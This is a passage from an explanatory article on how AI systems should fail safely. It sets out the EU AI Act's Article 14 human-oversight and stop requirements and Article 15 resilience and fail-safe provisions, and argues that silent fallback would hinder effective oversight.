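- The errors may not all be equally bad. An average of $100 tells a designer little if one error in 10,000 could kill someone.

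The last omission matters most in medicine and transport. Designers in these fields should first rule out any option that could cause a catastrophe, then compare the drawbacks of the rest.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on human oversight and fallback for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The controls required depend on the system and its risks.

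Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. It mentions redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", as one way to achieve this, but does not require a particular design. A company could therefore design its system either to stop or to carry on with a substitute.

Neither article explicitly bans silent fallback. But a person cannot notice an anomaly that a fallback hides, so a company that used silent fallback would find it hard to show that its oversight was effective. The Act also does not specify what a provider should do when a system has no safe state to halt in, or when halting would leave more work than people can handle.

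The two articles are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them. Cars and aircraft are largely outside both articles because the EU regulates their safety under separate transport laws.
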